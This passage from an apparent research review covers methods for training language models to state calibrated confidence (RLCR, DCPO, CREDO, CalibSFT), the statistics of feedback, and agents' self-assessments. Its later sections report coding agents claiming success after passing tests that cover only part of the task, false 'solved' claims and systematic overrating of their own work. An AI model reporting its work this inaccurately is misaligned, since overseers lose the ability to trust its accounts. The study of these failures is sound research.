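|---|---|---|---|
| **Ma and colleagues, mathematics** | 57.4%, 0.372 | 56.5%, 0.139 | 60.8%, 0.128 |
| **Ma and colleagues, code** | 51.4%, 0.287 | 48.2%, 0.186 | 51.5%, 0.175 |
| **Fan and colleagues, mathematics** | 70.6%, 0.199 | 68.2%, 0.159 | 72.2%, 0.217 |
| **Fan and colleagues, code** | 58.1%, 0.182 | 55.3%, 0.075 | 57.6%, 0.153 |

RLCR was less accurate than the correctness-only run in all four comparisons, by 0.9 to 3.2 points. The first row may understate the loss, because the same correctness-only model scored 60.4% when it didn't have to state a confidence, 3.9 points more than RLCR.

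Most of the drop in math accuracy came from the hardest problems. On AIME 2024, RLCR scored 32.8%, compared with 40.0% for the model that was rewarded only for correctness and also stated its confidence. On the easier MATH-500 and AMC 2023, RLCR scored 2 to 3 points higher. An AIME set has only 30 problems, so a few problems can produce a gap this large.

The factor of 2q is a possible explanation. On a hard problem, a model with suitably low confidence gains little from being right, so it has only a weak incentive to find the right answer. One of Tan and colleagues' rewards meets their conditions for safety but gives even less for being right at low confidence, about 0.1 at 10% confidence. On DeepMath, it produced accuracies 13 to 20 points below the correctness-only run, though the drops on the other datasets were small. This fits the explanation but doesn't establish it, because the rewards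 also differ in other ways.

Ma and colleagues attribute the trade-off to conflicting gradients. They define a model's confidence on a question as its average confidence across possible attempts, and assume that right attempts tend to have higher confidence than wrong ones. An overconfident model can then lower its average confidence by making confident attempts less often, but those attempts are more often right.

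The proof treats accuracy, the target for confidence, as fixed, so it leaves out how raising accuracy can reduce overconfidence. Suppose average confidence is 95% on right attempts and 85% on wrong ones. If training raises accuracy by 10 points by making right attempts more common, average confidence rises by only 1 point, and overconfidence shrinks by 9. The proof also leaves out a simpler way to reduce overconfidence, which is to state a lower number after the same answer. Accuracy and calibration could plausibly still conflict when a calibration penalty affects the reasoning itself, but there is no general reason why they must.

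### Separate updates for the answer and the confidence

DCPO, short for Decoupled Calibration Policy Optimization, removes that risk. The model writes its reasoning and answer, then a marker, then its confidence q. Correctness alone determines the update to everything before the marker. The update to the confidence depends only on the reward

−|q − t|, where t = λ · (group's hit rate) + (1 − λ) · a.

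The group's hit rate is the mean reward that ordinary GRPO only subtracts. DCPO also uses it as part of the target for confidence.

In the comparison by Ma and colleagues, DCPO matched the accuracy of correctness-only training and had a slightly lower ECE than RLCR. Recombining DCPO's two rewards into one lowered accuracy in mathematics from 60.8% to 57.3% and doubled ECE to 0.258. Dropping each attempt's own outcome from the target raised ECE to 0.209. Dropping the group's hit rate instead left ECE at 0.138 but lowered accuracy by 2 points.

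Training confidence separately from answers doesn't guarantee good discrimination. Damani and colleagues continued training their finished RLVR model with the Brier reward, applying it only to the analysis and the confidence. Accuracy stayed at 62.0% and ECE fell to 0.08, but AUROC was only 0.53, against 0.69 for RLCR. They suspect that a model already trained with RLVR is a poor starting point, or that learning both tasks together helps.

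The absolute difference in DCPO's reward is a strange choice. Ma and colleagues argue for the group's hit rate on the grounds that single outcomes make a noisy target. Under |q − a|, each outcome pushes q up or down by the same amount, with a variance of 4p(1 − p), whereas a fixed hit rate always pushes in the same direction. But the expected error against a single outcome is

p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q = p + (1 − 2p)q,

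which is a straight line in q. The best report is 100% if p is above one half and 0% if it is below. Under this score, single outcomes would be a bad target even without noise in the updates, because they favour extreme reports. Under the Brier score they favour p, and averaging over a group of eight attempts would still reduce the variance to an eighth.

Mixing the two targets doesn't fully fix this. If λ = ½ and the model gets a question right in 60% of its attempts, the target is 80% for a right attempt and 30% for a wrong one. A model that can't tell right attempts from wrong ones minimises its expected absolute error by always reporting 80%, which is 20 points too high. Ma and colleagues' theorem that DCPO yields the right confidence assumes a strictly proper scoring rule, and Tan and colleagues point out that DCPO's reward isn't one. The measured ECE was still low. With single outcomes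 as the only target, this is unsurprising because a model that reports only 0% or 100% has an ECE equal to the share of its reports that are mistaken.

### Confidence without a written number

The third method, CREDO (Confidence REaDOut), changes how the model expresses its confidence. RLCR and DCPO both have the model sample a number as text, and Fan and colleagues identify two problems with this. First, random variation in the number worsens the Brier score by exactly the number's variance, so a model that writes 60% half the time and 80% otherwise scores 0.01 worse than one that always writes 70%. Second, because the number is sampled, training can only try out numbers and compare their rewards.

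CREDO reserves two tokens, H and L, for high and low confidence. At a fixed place after the answer, it takes the model's scores z_H and z_L for these tokens and computes

c = 1 / (1 + exp(z_L − z_H)).

This is the probability of H when H and L are the only options. It varies smoothly with the model's parameters, so training can directly minimise its squared distance from a target. The target is again a mixture of the attempt's own outcome and the group's hit rate. The answer itself is still trained by reinforcement learning that rewards correctness.

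CREDO also uses the model's confidence to weight the attempts it trains on. An attempt gets more weight when the gap between its outcome and the model's confidence is larger than usual for its group, so a confident mistake counts for more than a confident success.

Averaged over three training runs, CREDO had the best accuracy and calibration in both mathematics and code. In one run on mathematics, its accuracy was 75.3% and its ECE 0.094. Without the extra weight for surprising outcomes, accuracy was 72.1%, about the same as DCPO's average. The gain in accuracy thus seems to depend on using confidence to guide how the model learns answers, not just on scoring confidence.

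In the same paper, Fan and colleagues replaced the confidence number that each trained model sampled with the average of the numbers it might have written, weighted by their probabilities. In mathematics, this raised the AUROC of the correctness-only model from 0.775 to 0.864, about the same as RLCR (0.852) and DCPO (0.858) measured in the same way. Its ECE hardly changed, from 0.199 to 0.192. Correctness-only training had therefore left the model able to rank its answers as well as the models trained on confidence, but its overall level of confidence was still wrong. In Ma and colleagues' runs, however, the stated confidence of a correctness-only model barely separated right answers from wrong ones in mathematics, so this result may depend on the prompt and the test problems.

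The rankings also call for caution because the developers of each method ran the comparisons in which it came out ahead, and results for the same method differ widely. DCPO cut ECE in mathematics by about two thirds in Ma and colleagues' runs but slightly increased it in Fan and colleagues'. Also, someone reading the model's text can't see CREDO's confidence unless the developer displays it.

CREDO's mixed target also doesn't reward reporting the exact probability that each attempt is correct. With equal weights and groups of eight, if a model solves a question 60% of the time and can identify a correct attempt with certainty, the best confidence to report for that attempt is about 83% rather than 100%. Fan and colleagues derive this shrinkage towards the question's average success rate and accept it in exchange for a less noisy target.

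### Normalisation and uncertain outcomes

A sound reward can still fail because of the training algorithm. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec attributed overconfidence about random outcomes to GRPO's division by the standard deviation of rewards.

Suppose a model always gives the same answer to a certain kind of question, and this answer is right 60% of the time. Its attempts at any one question are then all right or all wrong, and they differ only in stated confidence. For example, two attempts scored with the RLCR reward might state 50% and 70% confidence.

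| | Reward at 50% | Reward at 70% | Advantage of 70% | After division by the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Answer right (60% of questions)** | 0.75 | 0.91 | +0.08 | +1 |
| **Answer wrong (40%)** | −0.25 | −0.49 | −0.12 | −1 |
| **Average** | | | 0 | +0.2 |

Without the division, the higher report gains 0.08 on 60% of the questions and loses 0.12 on the other 40%. These cancel out, as they should, because the two reports are equally far from the true 60%. The division makes every gain and loss the same size, so the more frequent gains outweigh the losses and training favours 70%. Repeated updates then push the report towards 100%. In effect, the division turns the Brier score into the absolute error, under which only extreme reports are best. Training on more questions of this kind would only make the push more reliable.

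Damani and colleagues left the division out of their runs, as did Tan and colleagues. Ma and colleagues and Fan and colleagues both include it when they describe GRPO. If they also kept it when they reran RLCR, their results partly reflect the effect of the division. Ma and colleagues report that RLCR drove confidence towards extreme values, as we would expect if they kept the division.

*Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025), by Turtel and colleagues, applies reinforcement learning to forecasting and is where Damani and colleagues got the idea of omitting the division. Forecasting is the closest match to the weather forecaster's situation, because events settle the questions and nobody can know the answers in advance. A model that only gives the probability of an event also can't cheat by answering badly to make its forecast come true.

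Damani and colleagues tested random outcomes in an artificial task. The model saw up to five draws from five options with unknown probabilities, predicted the next draw and stated its confidence. It could also submit an invalid answer with zero confidence. After 10,000 training examples with the Brier-based reward, the model was right 34.4% of the time and had an ECE of 0.02. A model can therefore learn calibrated confidence even from single random outcomes, given a suitable score and no division. With the logarithmic score, the model submitted the invalid answer almost every time. On HotpotQA, where the model was more likely to be right, training with the logarithmic score avoided this problem and reached 59.5% accuracy with an ECE of 0.07.

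### Confidence habits from before the training

A reward can only reinforce confidence levels that the model states. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, sampled ten responses per question from three openly available models. Most stated confidence levels were one of a few high values, and fewer than 5% of responses gave a confidence below 50%. The same was true of the wrong answers.

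Such a habit slows down learning. If a model writes number i with probability πᵢ, and that number's expected reward is uᵢ, then the gradient on the score that determines πᵢ is

πᵢ · (uᵢ − average reward).

Confidence numbers that the model rarely writes therefore get small updates, even when they would score much better. Suppose an answer has a 50% chance of being right, and the model writes "95%" in 98 cases out of 100 and "50%" in the other two. Under the Brier score, "50%" scores −0.25 on average and "95%" scores −0.45, but the gradient towards "50%" is only about 0.004. If the model wrote each number half the time, the gradient would be about 0.05, nearly thirteen times as large.

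When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR, ECE fell but AUROC did not rise. The model had mainly learned how confident to be on average, and it kept shifting probability among a few confidence values that it used often. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on MinervaMath than on the easier MATH-500, but its mean confidence was only 9.7% lower.

The results of Damani and colleagues fit this account. Their main RLCR run started from a pretrained model and reached an AUROC of 0.69 on HotpotQA. They also applied RLCR to Qwen3-8B and an instruction-tuned OLMo-2 model, both already post-trained. The AUROC was only 0.58 for each, and Qwen3-8B still had an ECE of 0.23. The models also differ in other ways, so their starting habits may not fully explain the gap.

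As a remedy, Wang and colleagues propose CalibSFT, a stage of supervised training before the reinforcement learning. They sample 50 responses to each question and replace the confidence in each response with a target. The target is halfway between the fraction of the question's responses that are correct and that response's own outcome (1 if correct, 0 if wrong). Because the model always or never solves many of the questions, 61% of the targets are exactly 0 or 1, so they draw equal numbers of responses for each target value. The model learns confidence from all the drawn responses but reasoning only from the correct ones, so that it learns to express low confidence without learning to imitate its mistakes.

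Reinforcement learning then proceeds as usual. Wang and colleagues tested this with five methods, including RLCR and DCPO, on 16 sets of mathematical and general questions. Starting from CalibSFT reduced calibration error and improved discrimination for all five methods, while accuracy remained comparable.

Damani and colleagues had seen a similar benefit from a smaller intervention. Before the mathematics run, they trained the model on 500 examples in which another model, DeepSeek-R1, had written the analysis of possible errors. This warm-up raised AUROC after RLCR from 0.67 to 0.78, even though the examples contained no confidence numbers. But it lowered accuracy on other subjects from 50.9% to 43.8%. The model often found the right answer in its reasoning and then put an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding a line to the prompt telling it not to do that brought accuracy back to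 49.8%.

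## How much feedback is enough, and where it carries over

Damani and colleagues' warm-up improved discrimination with only 500 examples, while the reinforcement learning that followed used 15,000 problems. The number of grades may never have limited calibration, and simple sampling arithmetic supports this.

### How many outcomes a hit rate needs

Suppose that a model's answers at one level of confidence are right 80% of the time. In about 95% of samples of n independent answers, the observed hit rate lies within

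1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / n)

of the true one. With 200 judgements this margin is 5.5 percentage points, and with 1,000 it is 2.5. Halving the margin takes four times as many judgements, so early ones are worth far more than later ones.

The people in Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's training experiment made 200 judgements before their first round of feedback, and that round produced almost all of their improvement. If the judgements were spread evenly over six confidence levels from 50% to 100%, each level would have about 33, and the share correct at the 80% level would have a margin of error of about 14 points. This much feedback can show people that they are too confident overall, but it can hardly show whether their 80% judgements are further off than their 90% judgements.

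Training runs provide far more outcomes than this. Damani and colleagues' HotpotQA run had 20,000 questions with 32 attempts at each. Attempts at the same question tend to succeed or fail together, so they provide less information than 640,000 independent outcomes would. But even if all 32 attempts always agreed, 20,000 outcomes would be enough to estimate a hit rate of 80% to within 0.6 percentage points. Dividing them evenly among 100 kinds of question would still leave 200 for each kind.

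When the reward scores a model's stated confidence, a few thousand attempts can be enough to improve its calibration. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained Qwen2.5-7B in ALFWorld, a text game of household tasks. At every step, the model estimated the probability that the whole attempt would succeed, and the reward scored this estimate against the outcome. Each run used 2,880 attempts, spread over 120 updates with six attempts at each of four tasks. Across four versions of the reward, expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12. In a control run that rewarded the model only for using the correct format, ECE stayed at 0.43.

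Most of that improvement came from lower average confidence, which fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%. Only 5.7% of steps belonged to successful attempts, and always stating 5.7% would have given a Brier score of 0.054. The trained models scored between 0.044 and 0.054. Their discrimination over the first three steps did improve, with AUROC rising from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. The models had become better at recognising which tasks they would fail. They showed no clear improvement in ALFWorld at telling a successful attempt from a failed one at the same task, although a model trained separately in a second game, TextWorld, did improve at this in its early steps.

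### Calibration without knowledge of the subject

A theorem helps explain why the average level is so easy to learn. In *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998), Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved that a forecaster who sees each outcome before making the next forecast can become calibrated in the long run on any sequence of events, without knowing anything about what causes them.

A predictable rule can't guarantee this. An opponent who knows the rule could make it rain whenever the forecast is below 50% and keep it dry otherwise, and every level of forecast would then be wrong by at least 50 points. Foster and Vohra's forecaster avoids the trap by choosing at random between forecasts. One simple procedure of this type works as follows:

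1. For each permitted forecast (0%, 10% and so on up to 100%), keep a tally of how many more or fewer rainy days there have been than the forecasts implied.
2. If some level has a tally of exactly zero, use that level.
3. Otherwise, find two neighbouring levels where it has rained too often at the lower one and too rarely at the upper one. Such a pair must exist, because it can't rain on fewer than 0% or more than 100% of days.
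4. Choose between the two at random, favouring the one with the smaller error in proportion to the other's error.

Suppose there have been three rainy days too many at 60% and one too few at 70%. The forecaster says 60% with probability ¼ and 70% with probability ¾. Rain would add 0.4 to the excess at 60% or take 0.3 off the shortfall at 70%. Weighting each change by the existing error gives an expected change of

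¼ × 3 × 0.4 − ¾ × 1 × 0.3 = 0.075.

If it stays dry, the calculation is −¼ × 3 × 0.6 + ¾ × 1 × 0.7, which is also 0.075. The result is the same whether or not it rains, so no opponent can exploit the forecaster. The growth is small because the two levels are close together, and a fine enough scale makes the long-run calibration error as small as one likes.

This forecaster uses no information about current weather conditions. If half the days in a sequence are rainy, it may end up forecasting roughly a 50% chance of rain every day, which is calibrated but useless for deciding when to take an umbrella. Outcomes are therefore enough for calibration in principle, but discrimination requires knowing what distinguishes one case from another.

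The procedure needs a continuing supply of outcomes, as well as the stated probabilities and tallies that a correctness-only reward lacks. A model's weights are normally fixed after training, so from then on the model learns of outcomes only if they appear in its prompt. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, tested whether seeing outcomes in the prompt helps. They offered models nine programming tasks in a row, paying $1 for a success and deducting $1 for a failure. A model could decline a task, and it learned the result of each one it accepted. Each model could solve about half of the tasks.

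Every model's average predicted chance of success stayed above 50%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet learned to accept only about half the offers, which raised its profits, but its stated confidence fell much less than its acceptance rate. GPT-4.1 hardly changed. Most models became only slightly better at telling the tasks they would complete from the ones they would fail, and several smaller models got worse. But the models received very little feedback. Even with eight outcomes, a 50% success rate can be estimated only to within about 35 percentage points, and the models saw no outcome for tasks they declined.

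### Hit rates from a changing model and selected problems

Even a million outcomes can give a model the wrong estimate of its current accuracy, because models improve during training and the early outcomes come from a weaker version. In the HotpotQA run, accuracy rose from 39.7% to 63.0%. If it rose steadily, it averaged about 51% over the run, and a model that reported that average as its confidence at the end would be underconfident by about 12 points.

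Using only recent results would largely solve this. At that pace, accuracy changes by one point over about 860 questions, and even one outcome per question would be enough to estimate the current hit rate to within about 3 points. A changing hit rate can't explain the overconfidence that followed correctness-only training, because stale results from an improving model would make it underconfident. Pipelines that repeat problems may instead make a model overconfident on new ones, because it can do better on problems it has practised.

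Selection of problems distorts the record in another way. DAPO, a variant of GRPO that Gupta and Joshi describe, drops groups in which all attempts have the same reward. With a reward of 0 or 1, these are the groups that all succeed or all fail. If the model solves a problem with probability p and makes eight attempts, the average success rate in the remaining groups is

(p − p⁸) / (1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸).

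If each attempt succeeds with probability p = 0.99, all eight attempts succeed in 92.3% of groups. The average success rate in the remaining groups is (0.99 − 0.923) / (1 − 0.923), or about 87%.

| True success rate | 1% | 10% | 50% | 80% | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Groups kept** | 8% | 57% | 99% | 83% | 57% | 8% |
| **Success rate in kept groups** | 13% | 18% | 50% | 76% | 82% | 87% |

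Every remaining group contains at least one failure and one success, so its success rate is between 12.5% and 87.5%. A model that learned its confidence from these groups would be underconfident on easy problems and overconfident on hard ones.

The filter matters only where a model learns confidence from the filtered groups. A correctness-only reward doesn't teach confidence from any group, so the filter can't explain near-certainty after ordinary RLVR. When the reward also scores stated confidence, the effect depends on whether the developer filters on total reward or on correctness. Eight right answers with different stated confidence have different total rewards, so a filter on total reward would keep that group, while a filter on correctness would drop it because all eight are right.

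Dropping groups in which every response succeeded or every response failed can discard a lot of information about confidence. In Wang and colleagues' CalibSFT data, for example, most responses came from questions that the model always or never solved. Hathidara attributes part of what the ALFWorld agent learned to such groups. They provide no contrast between success and failure, but the reward still moves the agent's confidence on that task towards the shared outcome.

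### Agents' predictions about their own submissions

Coding agents, models that edit files and run commands over many steps, often train against test suites, which could make them good judges of finished code. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a collection of substantial changes to real software projects. After one agent had attempted a task, a fresh agent using the same model estimated the probability that the attempt had succeeded. The fresh agent could read the code but not run it.

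Some of these assessors saw only the task, before any attempt. Others reviewed the finished change, and a third group was told to look for bugs before giving an estimate. The table shows average predictions, with AUROC in brackets.

| | Actual success | Before the attempt | After ordinary review | After a search for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.2-Codex** | 35% | 70% (0.62) | 73% (0.58) | 61% (0.55) |
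| **Gemini 3 Pro** | 22% | 99% (0.53) | 77% (0.51) | 62% (0.57) |
| **Claude Opus 4.5** | 27% | 64% (0.64) | 61% (0.55) | 47% (0.64) |

Ordinary review did not help these models tell good work from bad. All three had a lower AUROC when they judged after seeing the solution than when they judged before the attempt, although none of the differences was statistically significant. In one case, an assessor gave a browser change a 45% chance of success because the task required an exact setting name that would be hard to find. After reading a plausible solution, the reviewer gave it an 82% chance, but the solution failed.

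Searching for bugs lowered the predictions by 12 to 15 points. GPT-5.2-Codex's predictions fell equally for working and failed solutions. The other two models' predictions fell more for failed solutions, as they should after a useful review, but the samples were too small to be sure. Even after the search for bugs, all three Brier scores (0.31, 0.51 and 0.26) were worse than the 0.25 from always predicting 50%.

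Kaddour and colleagues also fitted a statistical correction to GPT-5.2-Codex's ordinary reviews, which reduced their ECE from 0.42 to 0.01. This rescaling doesn't improve the AUROC of 0.58, so most of the corrected predictions must lie fairly close to the overall success rate of 35%. Foster and Vohra's forecaster achieves the same kind of calibration, which takes little ability to tell successes from failures.

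Assessing work in progress gave mixed results. In the same experiment, assessors became less confident as an attempt went on, by about the same amount whether or not it eventually succeeded. Three quarters of the way through, Claude Opus 4.5 predicted a success rate of only 17%. Barkan and colleagues had ten models estimate their own chances of success after every step on 500 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. There, the Claude Sonnet models instead became more overconfident as they progressed. Only four of the ten models predicted success significantly better after submitting than after the first step.

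Newer models differ in whether they overrate or underrate their own work. In preliminary experiments for *AgentTime* (2026), Ofengenden and Andriushchenko had agents rebuild programs from a compiled copy and its documentation, then score their own work from 0 to 100. Hidden tests provided the true score. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overrated themselves by about 20 points on average. In a later round, GPT-5.6 Sol also overrated itself, but Claude Opus 5 usually underrated itself, typically by more than 10 points. It gave itself 86% on two runs that scored 96.7% and 99.5%. Yet on one program both models guessed about 70% when their scores were 7% and 14.5%, so even a model that usually underrates itself can miss an almost complete failure.

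Models can also be badly overconfident about tasks that could hardly have been graded in training. Khaitan, Ortega and Fowl (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to choose unsolved problems in geometric analysis that it had at least a 50% chance of settling. On 87 of these problems, it predicted a 61.7% chance of success on average and solved 10.3%. It did tend to give higher predictions to the problems it solved. Choosing problems by the model's own estimates probably widened the gap, because that favours problems whose difficulty it has underestimated. The attempts also had no fixed budget, so the model might have solved some of the others with more work.

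### Passing tests as evidence of success

An agent can be confident in its code because it passed checks that cover only part of the task. In *FeatureArc* (2026), agents added features to software in successive stages. Their own last test passed in 73.8% of stages, but only 52.7% of those stages passed the hidden tests, barely more than the 50.4% for all stages. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) found that 59% of failed submissions by ten models followed a local test run with no failures. In a smaller sample of failures where the agent also claimed success, half of the last passing runs used the project's own test suite, so the agents' badly chosen tests were only part of the problem.

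*Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) suggests how training could cause this. Its agents operated business software, where faulty code produced an error message but a poor business decision usually didn't. They almost always reported success. The paper attributes this to coding agents getting plentiful feedback on whether their code runs, so that they learn to treat code that runs as a finished task. It doesn't include a training experiment to test this, but the explanation fits the cases where agents' own tests passed and hidden tests failed. More feedback of the same type would only strengthen the habit.

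Agents report their own success much more accurately when they can check nearly the same thing as the grader. *AutoformBench* (2026) had them write mathematics in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify proofs. Their final reports of "solved" or "unsolved" matched the grader's verdict in 2,959 of 2,969 cases, and all ten errors were false claims of success. Agreement was probably this high because Lean rejects most faulty work before an agent submits it. But agreement alone doesn't prove that agents can tell their successes from their failures, since an agent that solved nearly every problem could match the grader almost every time by always reporting success.

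### Confidence in a model's own responses

Agents may also overrate their work simply because it is theirs. In the June 2026 experiment by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, models were more confident in the same answer when it appeared as their own reply. The experiment included controls for two other explanations. Chat models' training, which differs from that of pretrained models, could inflate confidence, and so could the chat format in which they normally receive text, which separates the user's turns from the model's.

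To separate these effects, the researchers tested six pretrained models, their tuned versions without the chat format, and the tuned versions with it. Average ECE for answer probabilities on MMLU rose from 0.06 in the pretrained models to 0.19 after tuning and 0.22 with the chat format added, so tuning accounted for most of the increase.

They then kept the tuned model and chat format the same and changed only whether the answer appeared in the model's turn or the user's. Only one of the four options for a question can be correct, so confidence in them should add up to 100%. When each option appeared as the model's own reply, the average total was between 198% and 315%, depending on how they asked for confidence. When the user supplied the options, it was between 135% and 243%.

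The effect also appeared on questions without listed options. When an answer was in the model's turn, stated confidence averaged 10 points higher on grade-school mathematics and 16 points higher on open-ended MMLU questions. On multiple-choice MMLU, the difference for GPT-5.2 was 11 points.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that a model treats having produced an answer as a reason to believe it. They recommend presenting the answer as the user's when asking the model how confident it is, because doing so lowered expected calibration error. Much of the benefit may come from the model being less confident overall, since its confidence in right and wrong answers still largely overlapped.

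Agents' overconfidence can't come entirely from judging their own work. Kaddour and colleagues had two models review each other's solutions to 25 tasks, and both models were overconfident about both sets of solutions. GPT-5.2-Codex rated its own solutions 23 points higher than Gemini's, but Gemini rated GPT-5.2-Codex's solutions 19 points higher than its own.

### Whether a signal of uncertainty transfers

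An optimist could still expect confidence training to carry over to other tasks. If a model has a general internal signal of uncertainty, learning to report it on mathematics problems should also help on legal questions or software. The model would need only enough graded examples to learn to read that signal, rather than examples of every task.

Models have internal information about success that their output probabilities miss. In *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026) recorded the internal activations of three small coding models as they worked on command-line, database and Python tasks, then fitted simple classifiers to predict success. In all nine combinations of model and task type, a classifier that used activations had a higher AUROC than the methods that used only output probabilities. On 200 command-line tasks with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model,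 one such classifier reached 0.81, compared with 0.63 for calibrated output probabilities. But each classifier learned from graded tasks of the same type as its test tasks, so these results don't show that one signal works for all task types.

A better test of transfer is to train confidence on one subject and measure it on another. RLCR's results on other tasks were encouraging but incomplete. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics and tested it on eight sets of mathematics problems and eight sets of general questions. The mean confidence in the table is estimated as accuracy plus ECE, which assumes the model was overconfident throughout.

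| | Mathematics: accuracy | ECE | Estimated confidence | AUROC | General: accuracy | ECE | Estimated confidence | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Correctness only** | 64.2% | 0.32 | 96% | 0.73 | 43.9% | 0.52 | 95% | 0.64 |
| **RLCR** | 65.3% | 0.14 | 80% | 0.82 | 44.0% | 0.31 | 75% | 0.69 |
| **CalibSFT, then RLCR** | 67.2% | 0.09 | 76% | 0.86 | 45.7% | 0.18 | 64% | 0.71 |

Some discrimination transferred, since AUROC on the general questions rose from 0.64 to 0.69 and then 0.71 without any training on such questions. Average confidence transferred less well. Accuracy was about 21 points lower on the general questions than in mathematics, but the RLCR model's confidence was only about 5 points lower. With CalibSFT, confidence was about 12 points lower, which was still too small a drop. CalibSFT without reinforcement learning raised AUROC in mathematics from 0.72 to 0.80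 but lowered it on general questions from 0.66 to 0.61, so the model had learned some cues that didn't apply elsewhere.

A level of confidence that suits one task can be badly wrong on another. GPT-5.6 Sol was almost perfectly calibrated on Sánchez's chart quiz, but in the easier version of his document search it stated 98.5% confidence on average and was right 82.9% of the time. Its near-certainty had apparently matched its accuracy on the quiz only because the quiz was easy. People who learned to lower their confidence had much the same trouble when the questions became easier or harder. A few hundred graded document searches would be enough to correct the model's average confidence, but not to identify its wrong answers, since it gave all 123 answers at least 90% confidence.

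Evidence on transfer between agents' tasks is thinner. *Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026) adjusted the software around GPT-5.5 to improve its judgement of which command-line tasks it could do. On tasks from the same family, its Brier score improved by a statistically clear 0.048. On independent tasks it improved by 0.037, but with only 46 reports, the uncertainty range runs from a gain of 0.116 to a loss of 0.040, so whether the gain carries over remains open. GPT-4o did not improve measurably on either set of tasks.

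Training can also change which signal better predicts success. Before training, the token probabilities of Hathidara's model predicted success better than its stated confidence did in all three environments he tried. After training on recorded attempts, stated confidence was the better predictor in two of them, TextWorld and the shopping simulation WebShop, where its AUROC had risen to 0.72 and 0.85. Higher token probabilities now went with failure in both (AUROCs of 0.40 and 0.43), so anyone still relying on them would have tended to trust failed attempts over successful ones.
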